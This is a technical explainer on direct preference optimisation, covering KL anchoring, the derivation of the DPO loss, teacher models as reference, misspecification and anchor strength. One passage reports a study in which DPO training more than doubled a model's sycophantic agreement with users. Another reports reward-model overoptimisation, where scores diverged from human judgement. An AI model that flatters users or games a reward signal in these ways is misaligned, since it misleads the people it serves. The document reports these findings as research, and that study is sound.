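# Direct preference optimisation, teacher-anchored training and imitation of the reference model

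## Preference training with a fixed reference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labelled "better". Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, and measures that change against a second language model with frozen weights, called the reference model. Most developers use the model from before this training as the reference. Mathematically, the reference could also be another language model, including a stronger one that the developer would like the trained model to resemble. It is then no longer obvious whether the trained model (the student) is learning from the preferences or copying the stronger model (the teacher).

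### Probabilities, log-ratios and KL divergence

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) could therefore treat a language model as a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here the prompt is the situation and the answer is the action.

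Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.1. Real answers often run to hundreds of tokens, and the product of that many fractions becomes too small to compute with, so practitioners add logarithms instead. Here the sum, called the answer's log-probability, is −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30. Long answers usually have lower log-probabilities than short ones because their sums have more negative terms.

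The log-ratio for an answer is its log-probability under the policy in training minus its log-probability under the reference model. If the policy in training gives the three-token answer a probability of 0.1 and the reference model gives it 0.05, the log-ratio is log(0.1/0.05), or 0.69. A log-ratio of zero means both policies give the answer the same probability, and a negative one means the policy in training has become less likely than the reference model to write it.

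The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence extends the comparison from one answer to all of them. It is the average log-ratio over answers sampled from the first of the two policies:

KL(p ‖ q) = average of [log p(y) − log q(y)], over answers y sampled from p

The divergence is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the policies changes the result, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

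Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and the teacher answers "yes" 99% of the time while the student is split evenly. KL(student ‖ teacher) averages over the student's samples. Half of these are "yes", with a log-ratio of log(0.5/0.99) = −0.68, and half are "no", with a log-ratio of log(0.5/0.01) = 3.91, so the divergence is 1.61 nats. KL(teacher ‖ student) averages over the teacher's samples, which are nearly all "yes", so the rare "no" contributes little and the divergence is only 0.64 nats. If the teacher and student swap distributions, the two values swap as well.

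KL(student ‖ teacher), which the distillation literature calls reverse KL, averages over the student's samples. It therefore heavily penalises a student that writes things the teacher almost never writes, but only mildly penalises one that drops some of the teacher's answers. Forward KL, or KL(teacher ‖ student), averages over the teacher's samples and has the opposite bias. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with a teacher whose distribution has two peaks and a student that can form only one. Minimising forward KL spreads the student over both peaks and the low-probability region between them, while minimising reverse KL places it on one peak and leaves the other uncovered. The choice matters most when the student is too small to match its teacher exactly.

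### From human comparisons to a trained policy

The reference model comes from an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, people wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and a pretrained model learned to predict those answers token by token. Next, people ranked several model-written answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the fine-tuned model wrote answers to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more probable.

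Preference training usually asks people to compare answers rather than score them, since Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent numerical scores. Comparisons are noisy too, and the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Reward modelling therefore treats preferences as probabilistic, usually through the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a hidden score, its reward, and the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point and 88% when it leads by two. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because only differences matter, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged,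 and the derivation of DPO depends on this property.

In the reinforcement learning stage the policy does not simply chase the score. For each answer, the training code subtracts a penalty from the reward:

reward − beta × log-ratio of the policy to the reference model

The policy generates these answers itself, so the penalty averages beta times KL(policy ‖ reference). The anchored objective is the expected reward minus this penalty, and beta is the anchor strength. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that in practice the reference is the supervised model the policy started from.

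The main reason for the penalty is that a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a series of summarising policies against one reward model, with penalties of varying strength, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, human approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores became negatively correlated with human judgement.

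A better reward model would not remove the need for a penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues that maximising reward alone pushes a policy to put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, even if the scores are perfect. Developers want a model that can still produce a range of fluent text, and the reward does not measure range.

The penalty served a third purpose in the 2019 experiments, which is directly relevant to teachers. In one set of tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a passage, such as how positive it sounded, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. An anchor can therefore help define a good answer as well as limit how far the trained model drifts, and what it contributes depends on which model serves as the reference.

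DPO starts from the same anchored objective but doesn't use a separate reward model. In its original form, it also doesn't sample from the policy during training. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, its main effect was to make preference training more accessible, since it needs less computing power and is much easier to implement. After its release in May 2023, developers used it or a variant to train Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3, among other models.

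### Two ways to copy a teacher

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's behaviour. In the simpler form, the developer uses supervised fine-tuning to train the student on answers the teacher generated. This needs only text, so it works even when the teacher's probabilities are unavailable. Given enough samples, it amounts to minimising KL(teacher ‖ student). A developer who has the probabilities can train the student to match them at each position in the teacher's text, which provides more information than the single token the teacher sampled.

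Either way, the student trains only on text that the teacher wrote. Once deployed, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, without having been trained to recover from them. Song and Zheng cite a classical result from imitation learning that if a learner has a small error rate at each step on the expert's path, its total error can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the number of steps. An answer ten times as long could then have a hundred times the total error. This is only an upper bound, but it explains the interest in training the student on its own text.

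The alternative is on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at every point in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The version that needs the least memory and computation uses only the tokens the student chose. It raises the probability of those to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does, and lowers the rest. This can suppress a bad token without indicating a good replacement. Comparing the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary fixes that, but takes more memory and computation. Neither version guarantees good training targets, because even a capable teacher may predict poorly when it has to continue from a student's mistake.

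Summing the divergence between student and teacher at each token, then averaging over answers the student wrote, gives KL(student ‖ teacher) for whole answers. This is the same quantity as the RLHF penalty when the teacher is the reference model. The anchored objective with a teacher as reference, or teacher-anchored objective, is therefore a reward term plus a distillation term. In principle, the student learns from preferences and imitates the teacher at the same time, and the developer sets the balance between the two by choosing beta.

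It is harder to say whether DPO delivers that mixture. In its usual form, it trains on a fixed set of pairs and never samples from the student. For each pair, the loss uses only two numbers from the teacher, its log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers. On-policy distillation, by contrast, gives the student a target at every token it writes. DPO provides much less information about the teacher, and it is not clear in advance that this is enough to produce imitation.

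Copying can also come from the preference pairs, whatever the reference model is. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, built 125,000 of their DPO pairs by a fixed rule, with Qwen3-32B writing every preferred answer and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B writing every rejected one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after the DPO stage. Training on the rule-built pairs alone produced more of it than training on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. The pairs seem to have introduced this behaviour even though nobody had marked agreeing with the user as better. When a student drifts towards its teacher, the cause may therefore be the anchor, the authorship of the answers or both, and a run that changes both together cannot separate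 their effects.

### Where developers use these methods in 2026

DPO is still used mainly for tasks where quality is easier to recognise than to specify. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) used more than 100,000 preference pairs to improve writing, instruction following and safety, and found that preference learning helped most on tasks of this kind. *Jais 2* (2026) applied DPO to its Arabic-centred models with more than 200,000 pairs.

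*Apertus 1.5* (2026), from the Swiss AI Initiative, gives the fullest account. The developers applied DPO after reinforcement learning, and the average score on their development benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70-billion one. Most of this work used online DPO, in which the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, a judge model scores them, and the best and worst become the pair. In a side experiment on the smaller model, starting from the supervised checkpoint, online DPO raised the score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, from 80.2 to 86.1. Offline DPO, on a fixed set of answers from 24 other models, left it at 80.0. The developers attribute the difference to training on the policy's own answers, which is plausible, but the two recipes also differed in judge and anchor strength, so the experiment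 doesn't isolate that effect.

Developers use on-policy distillation for a different purpose, to merge specialist models. They train separate models for mathematics, coding and so on, usually with reinforcement learning, and then distil them all into one student. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek's previous pipeline with this method, using more than ten teachers. It compared the student with the teachers across the whole vocabulary at each token, because the less compute-intensive version gave noisy gradients and often unstable training. NVIDIA added a multi-teacher stage in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and kept it for the larger of the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), where some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then declined as distillation continued. *Motif 3* (2026) comes closest to pure imitation. Seven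 specialists score the student's tokens, and the loss contains neither a task reward nor a penalty for moving away from a separate reference model.

Some developers use distillation and DPO one after the other. *Limite 1B* (2026) first trained the student to match the teacher's 32 highest token probabilities at each position of the teacher's own solutions, then ran one epoch of offline DPO. The smaller Apertus model went through DPO first and then a short round of self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model with written feedback added to its prompt. Each stage had its own loss. Using the teacher as DPO's reference model combines the influence of the teacher and the preference data in a single loss.

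## Deriving the loss from the anchored reward objective

The DPO loss is derived by solving the anchored objective analytically and rewriting it in terms of preference pairs. We can do this for one prompt at a time, so we leave the prompt out of the notation. Let p(y) be the probability that the policy in training assigns to answer y, q(y) the probability that the reference model assigns to it, and r(y) its reward.

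### The policy that maximises the objective

For one prompt, the anchored objective is

sum over all y of p(y) × [r(y) − beta × log(p(y)/q(y))]

The solution is the set of probabilities p(y) that makes this sum as large as possible. The probabilities must add up to one, and a Lagrange multiplier is the standard way to handle such a constraint. It adds the term lambda × (1 − sum of all p(y)), where lambda is a number whose value is still unknown. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every p(y) is zero:

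r(y) − beta × log(p(y)/q(y)) − beta − lambda = 0

Moving the log-ratio to one side and dividing by beta gives

log(p(y)/q(y)) = r(y)/beta − (1 + lambda/beta)

The bracket on the right is the same for every answer. After taking exponentials it becomes a constant factor, and the requirement that the probabilities add up to one fixes its size. The optimal policy, p*, is therefore

p*(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

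where Z = sum over all y of q(y) × exp(r(y)/beta)

Z is the normaliser. The second derivative of the objective is −beta/p(y), which is always negative, so the solution is the only maximum.

The optimal policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Beta determines how much a given difference in reward changes the odds between two answers. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by exactly beta, the odds of the first against the second are e times (about 2.7 times) what they were under the reference model.

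Suppose beta is 1 and the reference model is a teacher that gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the teacher's most probable answer has the lowest reward.

| Answer | Teacher's probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio, optimum to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
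| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 | 1.23 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 2.154 (this is Z) | 1.00 | |

C has the highest reward, but B is the most probable answer at the optimum because the teacher rarely writes C. A student that copied the teacher exactly would score 0.5 on the objective, which is the teacher's average reward with no penalty. A student that always wrote C would score −0.30, which is a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 2.30. The optimum scores 0.77.

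There is a second route to the same answer, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses for the whole trajectories of an AI agent. Substituting the formula for p* back into the objective shows that, for any policy p,

objective = beta × log Z − beta × KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the divergence is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the best policy. This version also shows how far a policy's score falls below the optimum's. The student that always writes C is 1.07 nats from p*, and its score is lower by the same amount.

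*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/beta) is the evidence from the reward, and p* is the posterior. In this interpretation, choosing a reference means assuming which answers are plausible before seeing the preferences. This description fits a teacher at least as well as an untrained copy of the student.

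The closed form is older than DPO. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) considers a controller that can change the random movements of a system but is penalised by the KL divergence from its uncontrolled behaviour. Lagrange multipliers give a solution of the same form, with each uncontrolled probability multiplied by an exponential and then normalised. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) reaches this form by putting a hard limit on the divergence instead of a penalty, and beta appears as the Lagrange multiplier on that limit. The exponent contains the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the average in that situation. The method then trains a policy to imitate recorded actions, giving the most weight to those with the highest advantage.

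That method needs a reward for every recorded action. DPO applies the formula in the opposite direction and infers the rewards from the policy.

### From the optimum to a loss on pairs

The formula for p* is little use on its own, because nobody can compute Z for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 possible answers that are 100 tokens long, and Z is a sum over all of them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by solving for the reward:

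r(y) = beta × log(p*(y)/q(y)) + beta × log Z

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second term is the same for every answer to the prompt. In the three-answer example, the implicit rewards are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, the log-ratios in the last column of the table. Each is 0.77 below the true reward, because log Z is 0.77, but the differences between them are the same as those between the true rewards.

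Gaps are all that the Bradley–Terry model needs. For a preferred answer y+ and a rejected answer y−, the model is

P(y+ preferred to y−) = σ(r(y+) − r(y−))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When the expression for the reward replaces both r(y+) and r(y−), the term beta × log Z appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. This leaves

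P(y+ preferred to y−) = σ(beta × [log(p*(y+)/q(y+)) − log(p*(y−)/q(y−))])

The two log-ratios contain four log-probabilities, two from each model. A policy's margin on a pair is its log-probability for the preferred answer minus its log-probability for the rejected one. If we group the terms by model, the expression in square brackets is the optimal policy's margin minus the reference model's.

The last step replaces the unknown p* with the student and fits it to the recorded preferences as in ordinary reward modelling, by minimising the negative logarithm of their probability, averaged over the pairs:

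DPO loss = average of −log σ(beta × [student's margin − reference model's margin])

Each policy is the optimum for its own implicit reward, so a search over policies is also a search over reward functions. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function matches the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt, as long as the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. Their paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this result.

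In the example, a person with those rewards would choose C over A 88% of the time, since σ(2) = 0.88. The teacher's margin for C over A is log(0.1/0.6), or −1.79. To predict that rate, the student's margin has to be 2 higher than the teacher's, or 0.21. This is the student's margin at the optimum, where C has a probability of 0.34 and A has 0.28.

### Where the teacher enters

The derivation requires only that q be a fixed probability distribution that assigns nonzero probability to the answers. It does not use the student's initial weights, so q can be either a teacher or an earlier version of the student.

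Using one model for both purposes goes back to the RLHF experiments of Ziegler and colleagues. Other work in reinforcement learning had already used separate models. In the method of Peng and colleagues, the reference policy is a mixture of all the policies that generated the stored data.

In *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026) carry out the derivation with a teacher as the reference model and get the same optimum, implicit reward and gradient. The teacher is the same underlying model as the student, but its prompt includes extra material, such as a worked solution. They also prove that the optimal policy always scores at least as well as the teacher on the teacher-anchored objective. This follows because the teacher is one of the policies over which the objective is maximised. The teacher's penalty is zero, so a policy that scores higher than the teacher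 after its own penalty is subtracted must have a higher average reward. In the three-answer example, the average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06. The gain is in whatever the reward measures, so a student trained on pairs that reflect some other preference will improve on the teacher in that other respect.

A teacher that is much larger than the student does not need to stay in memory during training. Lambert points out that developers can compute the reference model's log-probabilities for the whole data set beforehand and store them.

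### How one pair changes the student

The gradient shows how the loss acts on the student's weights. Write u for beta × [student's margin − reference model's margin]. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u), and the reference model's margin is a constant, so for one pair

gradient = −beta × σ(−u) × [gradient of log p(y+) − gradient of log p(y−)]

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so it raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The original paper's main text states the gradient correctly, but an intermediate line in its appendix swaps the two answers.

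The factor σ(−u) is the pair's weight, and it lies between 0 and 1. The weight is close to 1 when the student's margin is far below the reference model's, one half when the two margins are equal, and close to 0 when the student's margin is far above. Beta controls how sharply the weight changes with the difference between the margins.

The reference model appears only in the weight. The square brackets contain only the student's gradients, so for a single pair, a different reference model changes the size of the update but not its direction. Every token in an answer also gets the same weight, as the token-by-token version in Yu and colleagues shows, so a teacher in this role can't indicate which word in an answer was the mistake. It influences the student over many pairs, by making some count more than others and by determining where their gradients balance.

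In the example, the opposing pushes balance at the optimum. When a person compares C with A, 88% of the labels favour C, each with a weight of 0.12 at that point, and 12% favour A, each with a weight of 0.88. Multiplying share by weight gives the same result for both groups, so the average push is zero. Disagreement among the labels stops the student from moving further, since the loss has no separate penalty term to do so. If the labels all favour one response, there is no opposing push, which complicates the choice of anchor strength.

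If the student starts as the reference model, the two have equal margins on every pair, so u is zero and all the weights are one half at the start of training. Conversely, if the two models have equal margins on every possible pair of answers, the log-ratio of student to reference must be the same for all answers. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so that log-ratio must be zero and the two policies are identical. A real data set contains only some of the possible answers, so a different policy could produce the same margins on it, but this is very unlikely across thousands of pairs.

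When the reference is a teacher, the starting weights can differ widely. The table shows the weight on a pair in which C is preferred to A for three students, all with the teacher from the example and beta set to 1.

| Student's starting probabilities (A, B, C) | Student's margin | Teacher's margin | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 (same as the teacher) | −1.79 | −1.79 | 0.50 |
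| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | −1.79 | 0.14 |
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | −4.50 | −1.79 | 0.94 |

The evenly split student barely learns from this pair. It has no preference between A and C, but the teacher favours A, so relative to the teacher the student already leans towards C. It would learn much more from a pair with the opposite label, which would have a weight of 0.86. The third student favours A more strongly than the teacher, so it gets nearly the full push towards C.

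When the student starts as a copy of the reference model, the loss on every pair begins at −log(0.5), or about 0.69. If a run that should use a separate teacher also begins at 0.69 on every pair, the code has almost certainly loaded the student as its own reference.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The first was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could plot reward against KL divergence. For a given divergence, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores directly. On the second task, summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. On the third, single-turn dialogue, DPO was the only method that improved on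 the preferred answers in the data set without heavy computation.

These results established that a simple loss could match reinforcement learning on small models. They provide less evidence about using a teacher as the reference, because every experiment used the student's own starting point and so tested the loss in the special case where all the weights begin at one half.

### What the derivation assumes

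The derivation guarantees that DPO finds the optimum of the anchored objective, but only if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, there is enough data, the reference model covers the answers, and the student can represent any distribution over them.

The Bradley–Terry assumption lets the normaliser cancel and sets the unit in which reward is measured. It also constrains how preference rates fit together. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each gap in reward is one point, so they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. Suppose the observed figure is only 60%, perhaps because people judge A and C by a different standard. No set of rewards then fits all three figures, and minimising the loss gives a compromise that depends on how often each comparison appears in the data. The student still learns from the comparisons, but it is no longer the optimum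 for any reward that people actually hold.

Enough data means enough comparisons to estimate each preference rate and to connect all the answers. If one answer is truly preferred to another 73% of the time, ten comparisons have about a 4% chance of all going the same way, in which case no finite gap in reward fits the labels best. If no chain of comparisons connects two answers, the loss leaves the gap between them undetermined. Real data sets often contain a single comparison for each pair, so developers rely on the model to generalise from similar prompts. The loss also does not directly constrain answers that appear in no pair, and probability can move to them during training.

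The formula for p* multiplies by q(y), so an answer that the reference model does not cover, meaning one it gives zero probability, also has zero probability at the optimum, however high its reward. Similarly, in Todorov's control problem, a controller cannot create a transition that the uncontrolled system never makes. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but a very small one has a similar effect when the anchor is strong, so a student strongly anchored to a teacher also tends to miss good answers that the teacher rarely gives. Suppose a teacher gives one answer a probability of 0.5 and a better answer one in a million. With beta at 1, the better answer needs a reward more than 13 points higher before the optimal student writes it as often. With beta at 0.1, it needs only 1.3 points.

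Gopalan and colleagues describe an earlier counterexample in which poor coverage causes a different problem. A policy's implicit reward is close to the true reward on average, but the policy is far from the reference model because its reward errors occur on answers the reference model almost never produces.

### When the student cannot represent the optimum

The derivation assumes that each p(y) can be chosen freely. In a real model, all the probabilities depend on the same weights, so a change that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* had already noted that a given model may be unable to represent the optimal policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) worked out how this affects DPO in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*.

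They show that minimising the DPO loss amounts to choosing, from the implicit rewards the student can express, the one whose predicted preference rates are closest to the true rates. The distance is the sum of the KL divergences between these rates over all pairs of answers, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the student can express the true reward, the weighting is harmless because one policy fits every pair perfectly. Otherwise, the student must fit some pairs badly, and how often each pair appears determines which ones.

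Their counterexample has three answers, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a reference model that gives each a probability of one third. The student has one adjustable number, theta. The student's probabilities are proportional to exp(theta), exp(−theta) and 1, so it can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. The first answer's reward is one point higher, and with beta at 1 the student can match this difference exactly by setting theta to 1. That setting also makes the second answer, the best of the three, the least likely.

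| Policy (beta = 1) | Answer worth 2 | Answer worth 3 | Answer worth 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Optimum for an unrestricted student | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 2.58 |
| Restricted student, anchored objective | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |
| Restricted student, DPO on these pairs | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |

DPO leaves this student worse than the reference model, even with unlimited data, accurate Bradley–Terry labels, exact optimisation and full coverage (the reference model gives every answer the same probability). Reinforcement learning on the anchored objective, with the same restricted student and the correct reward, improves on the reference. The results differ because reinforcement learning averages over answers that the student writes, so the neglected best answer still counts, while DPO averages over the pairs in the data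 set. If most of the comparisons had been between the first and second answers, DPO would have moved theta in the right direction.

The student in this example has one adjustable parameter, while a language model has billions, so the example proves that the failure is possible but not how common it is. It does show that accurate labels alone don't make the choice of pairs irrelevant. That choice wouldn't matter for an unrestricted student with unlimited data, but for a real student, the mix of pairs helps determine which policy training produces.

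Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, which adds a free number to the implicit reward of every answer in the training set. These numbers can absorb the part of the reward that the student cannot express. A penalty confines them to adjustments that would leave the result of reinforcement learning unchanged, at least when the anchor is strong and the student stays near the reference model. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general set of preference pairs, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The original model scored 25.4%, the DPO model 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO scored 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These large gains are stronger evidence for the method than for the diagnosis, because a free number for each answer could also absorb mislabelled pairs, which would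 help even a student that could represent the optimum.

Using a separate teacher makes the problem harder. The analysis assumes that the student can represent the reference model exactly, which is true when the student starts as the reference. Such a student can express an implicit reward of zero everywhere by keeping its initial weights. A small student with a large teacher may be unable to do this, because it would have to reproduce the teacher exactly. AuxDPO also does not carry over directly, because its penalty uses the gradient of the reference model's log-probabilities with respect to the student's weights, and an external teacher's probabilities do not depend on those weights.

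## Setting the strength of the anchor

The formula for the optimal policy divides every reward by beta, so a larger beta keeps the optimum closer to the reference model. With a teacher as the reference and a very large beta, the best policy under the anchored objective is almost a copy of the teacher. The DPO loss may or may not lead to the same policy, depending on the labels. Many preference data sets have only one label per pair, and on these the loss has the same minimum for every beta. Developers still find that beta matters a great deal on such data, mostly because they stop training long before the minimum.

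### How the optimum approaches the reference

When beta is large compared with the differences in reward, exp(r(y)/beta) is approximately 1 + r(y)/beta. The normaliser Z is the average of exp(r(y)/beta) over the reference model's answers, so it is approximately 1 + m/beta, where m is the reference model's average reward. Dividing one by the other gives, to first order,

p*(y) ≈ q(y) × [1 + (r(y) − m)/beta]

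Each answer gains or loses probability in proportion to how far its reward is from the average. The average reward rises by about Var(r)/beta, where Var(r) is the variance of the reward over the reference model's answers. The KL divergence from the reference is about Var(r)/(2 × beta²). Increasing beta tenfold therefore cuts the reward gain to a tenth and the divergence to a hundredth.

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) derives the exact rates behind these approximations with respect to 1/beta. As 1/beta increases from zero, the optimum's average reward grows at a rate equal to the reward's variance under that optimum. Its KL divergence from the reference grows at 1/beta times that variance. Variance is never negative, so a stronger anchor can never move the exact optimum further from the reference.

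In the three-answer example, the teacher's average reward is 0.5 and the variance is 0.45.

| Beta | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 1.064 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.569 | 0.315 | 0.116 | 0.546 | 0.0023 |
| 100 | 0.597 | 0.301 | 0.102 | 0.505 | 0.00002 |
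| No limit (the teacher) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0 |

At beta 10, the approximations give a reward gain of 0.045 and a divergence of 0.00225, both close to the exact values. At beta 1 they are already rough, giving a divergence of 0.225 when the true value is 0.30.

The strength of the anchor depends only on the ratio of reward to beta. Multiplying every reward by ten cancels a tenfold increase in beta, and on-policy distillation methods with a reward-scaling factor adjust the same ratio by changing the reward. In DPO, the Bradley–Terry model sets the unit of reward, so the preference rates in the data determine how strong an anchor a given beta provides.

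In the limit of an infinitely strong anchor, a student that serves as its own reference does not change at all. If the reference is a separate teacher, the student has to change enough to copy it, so strengthening the anchor can move the student further from its initial weights.

### Labels that all point one way

Suppose many people compare the same two answers, and a share s of them prefer the first. The average loss on this pair is −s × log σ(u) − (1 − s) × log σ(−u), where u is again beta times the difference between the student's margin and the reference model's. The loss is lowest when σ(u) equals s, which means

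student's margin = reference model's margin + log(s/(1 − s))/beta

When people disagree about which answer is better, DPO approaches the reference model as beta grows. If 90% of people prefer the first answer, the log-odds of that preference are 2.2. At beta 10, the student's log-probability margin between the two answers ends up 0.22 nats above the reference model's, which multiplies the odds between them by 1.25. At beta 0.1, the margin ends up 22 nats above the reference model's, which multiplies the odds by about 3.5 billion.

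Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that when everyone prefers the first answer, the rejected answer has a probability of zero at the optimum, whether beta is 0.1 or 10. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a preference rate of 100% only if the gap in reward is infinite, and no finite penalty can outweigh an infinite reward. The same happens when people disagree but the few labels collected for a pair all agree, as they always do when there is only one.

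Azar and colleagues confirmed this with a policy that had only three possible answers and one consistent label for each pair. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved all the probability to the top answer at every beta they tried. The loss also pushes the probability of an answer that never wins towards zero. They expect this to be the more common problem in real data, where most answers appear only once or twice and many never win.

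They argue that ordinary RLHF is less exposed because developers regularise the reward model. The regularised model underfits, which keeps its rewards finite and lets the KL penalty balance them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

### Losses with a finite target

Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It uses a bounded reward, the probability that a person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. This lies between 0 and 1, so a large enough beta always outweighs it. The loss becomes

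IPO loss = average of [student's margin − reference model's margin − 1/(2 × beta)]²

The student now has a finite target, and the squared loss pulls it back if it overshoots. The table compares how far, in nats, each loss moves the student's margin from the reference model's for a single pair in isolation.

| Share preferring the first answer | DPO, beta 10 | DPO, beta 0.1 | IPO, beta 10 | IPO, beta 0.1 |
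|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 4.1 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.22 | 22 | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 0.46 | 46 | 0.05 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 0.05 | 5.0 |

IPO treats a 99% preference almost the same as a unanimous one, which makes it safe to use when each pair has only one label. DPO and IPO also measure reward in different units, so a beta that works well for one will not work well for the other.

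A smaller change to DPO, called cDPO, has a similar effect. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) compares it with related losses. cDPO treats each label as wrong with a small probability that the developer chooses. If that probability is 10%, a unanimous pair has the same finite target as a pair with 90% agreement in ordinary DPO.

### What early stopping changes

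Azar and colleagues note that developers can also limit overfitting by stopping early. The push on a pair shrinks as the student's margin grows, so training on one-sided labels slows down long before the margin becomes extreme. Kruzhilov models this by assuming that a pair stops having any effect once the derivative of its loss with respect to the margin falls below some tolerance. The tolerance stands for gradient noise, the decaying learning rate and the limited number of steps. If the student starts as the reference, the margin moves by

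change in margin = log(beta/tolerance − 1)/beta

With a tolerance of 0.001, for example, the change is 46 nats at beta 0.1, 6.9 at beta 1 and 0.9 at beta 10. So beta controls how far a finite run moves from the reference, even though it does not affect where an infinitely long run would end.

This protection depends on the student starting as a copy of the reference. With a separate teacher, stopping early keeps the student near its own initial weights, which may be far from the teacher. A very large beta doesn't solve the problem when the labels are one-sided. As beta grows, the DPO loss divided by beta approaches the teacher's margin minus the student's, or zero if that difference is negative. The student therefore learns only from pairs on which its margin is below the teacher's, and the loss does not lower margins that are already higher.

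### Between the reference and the preferences

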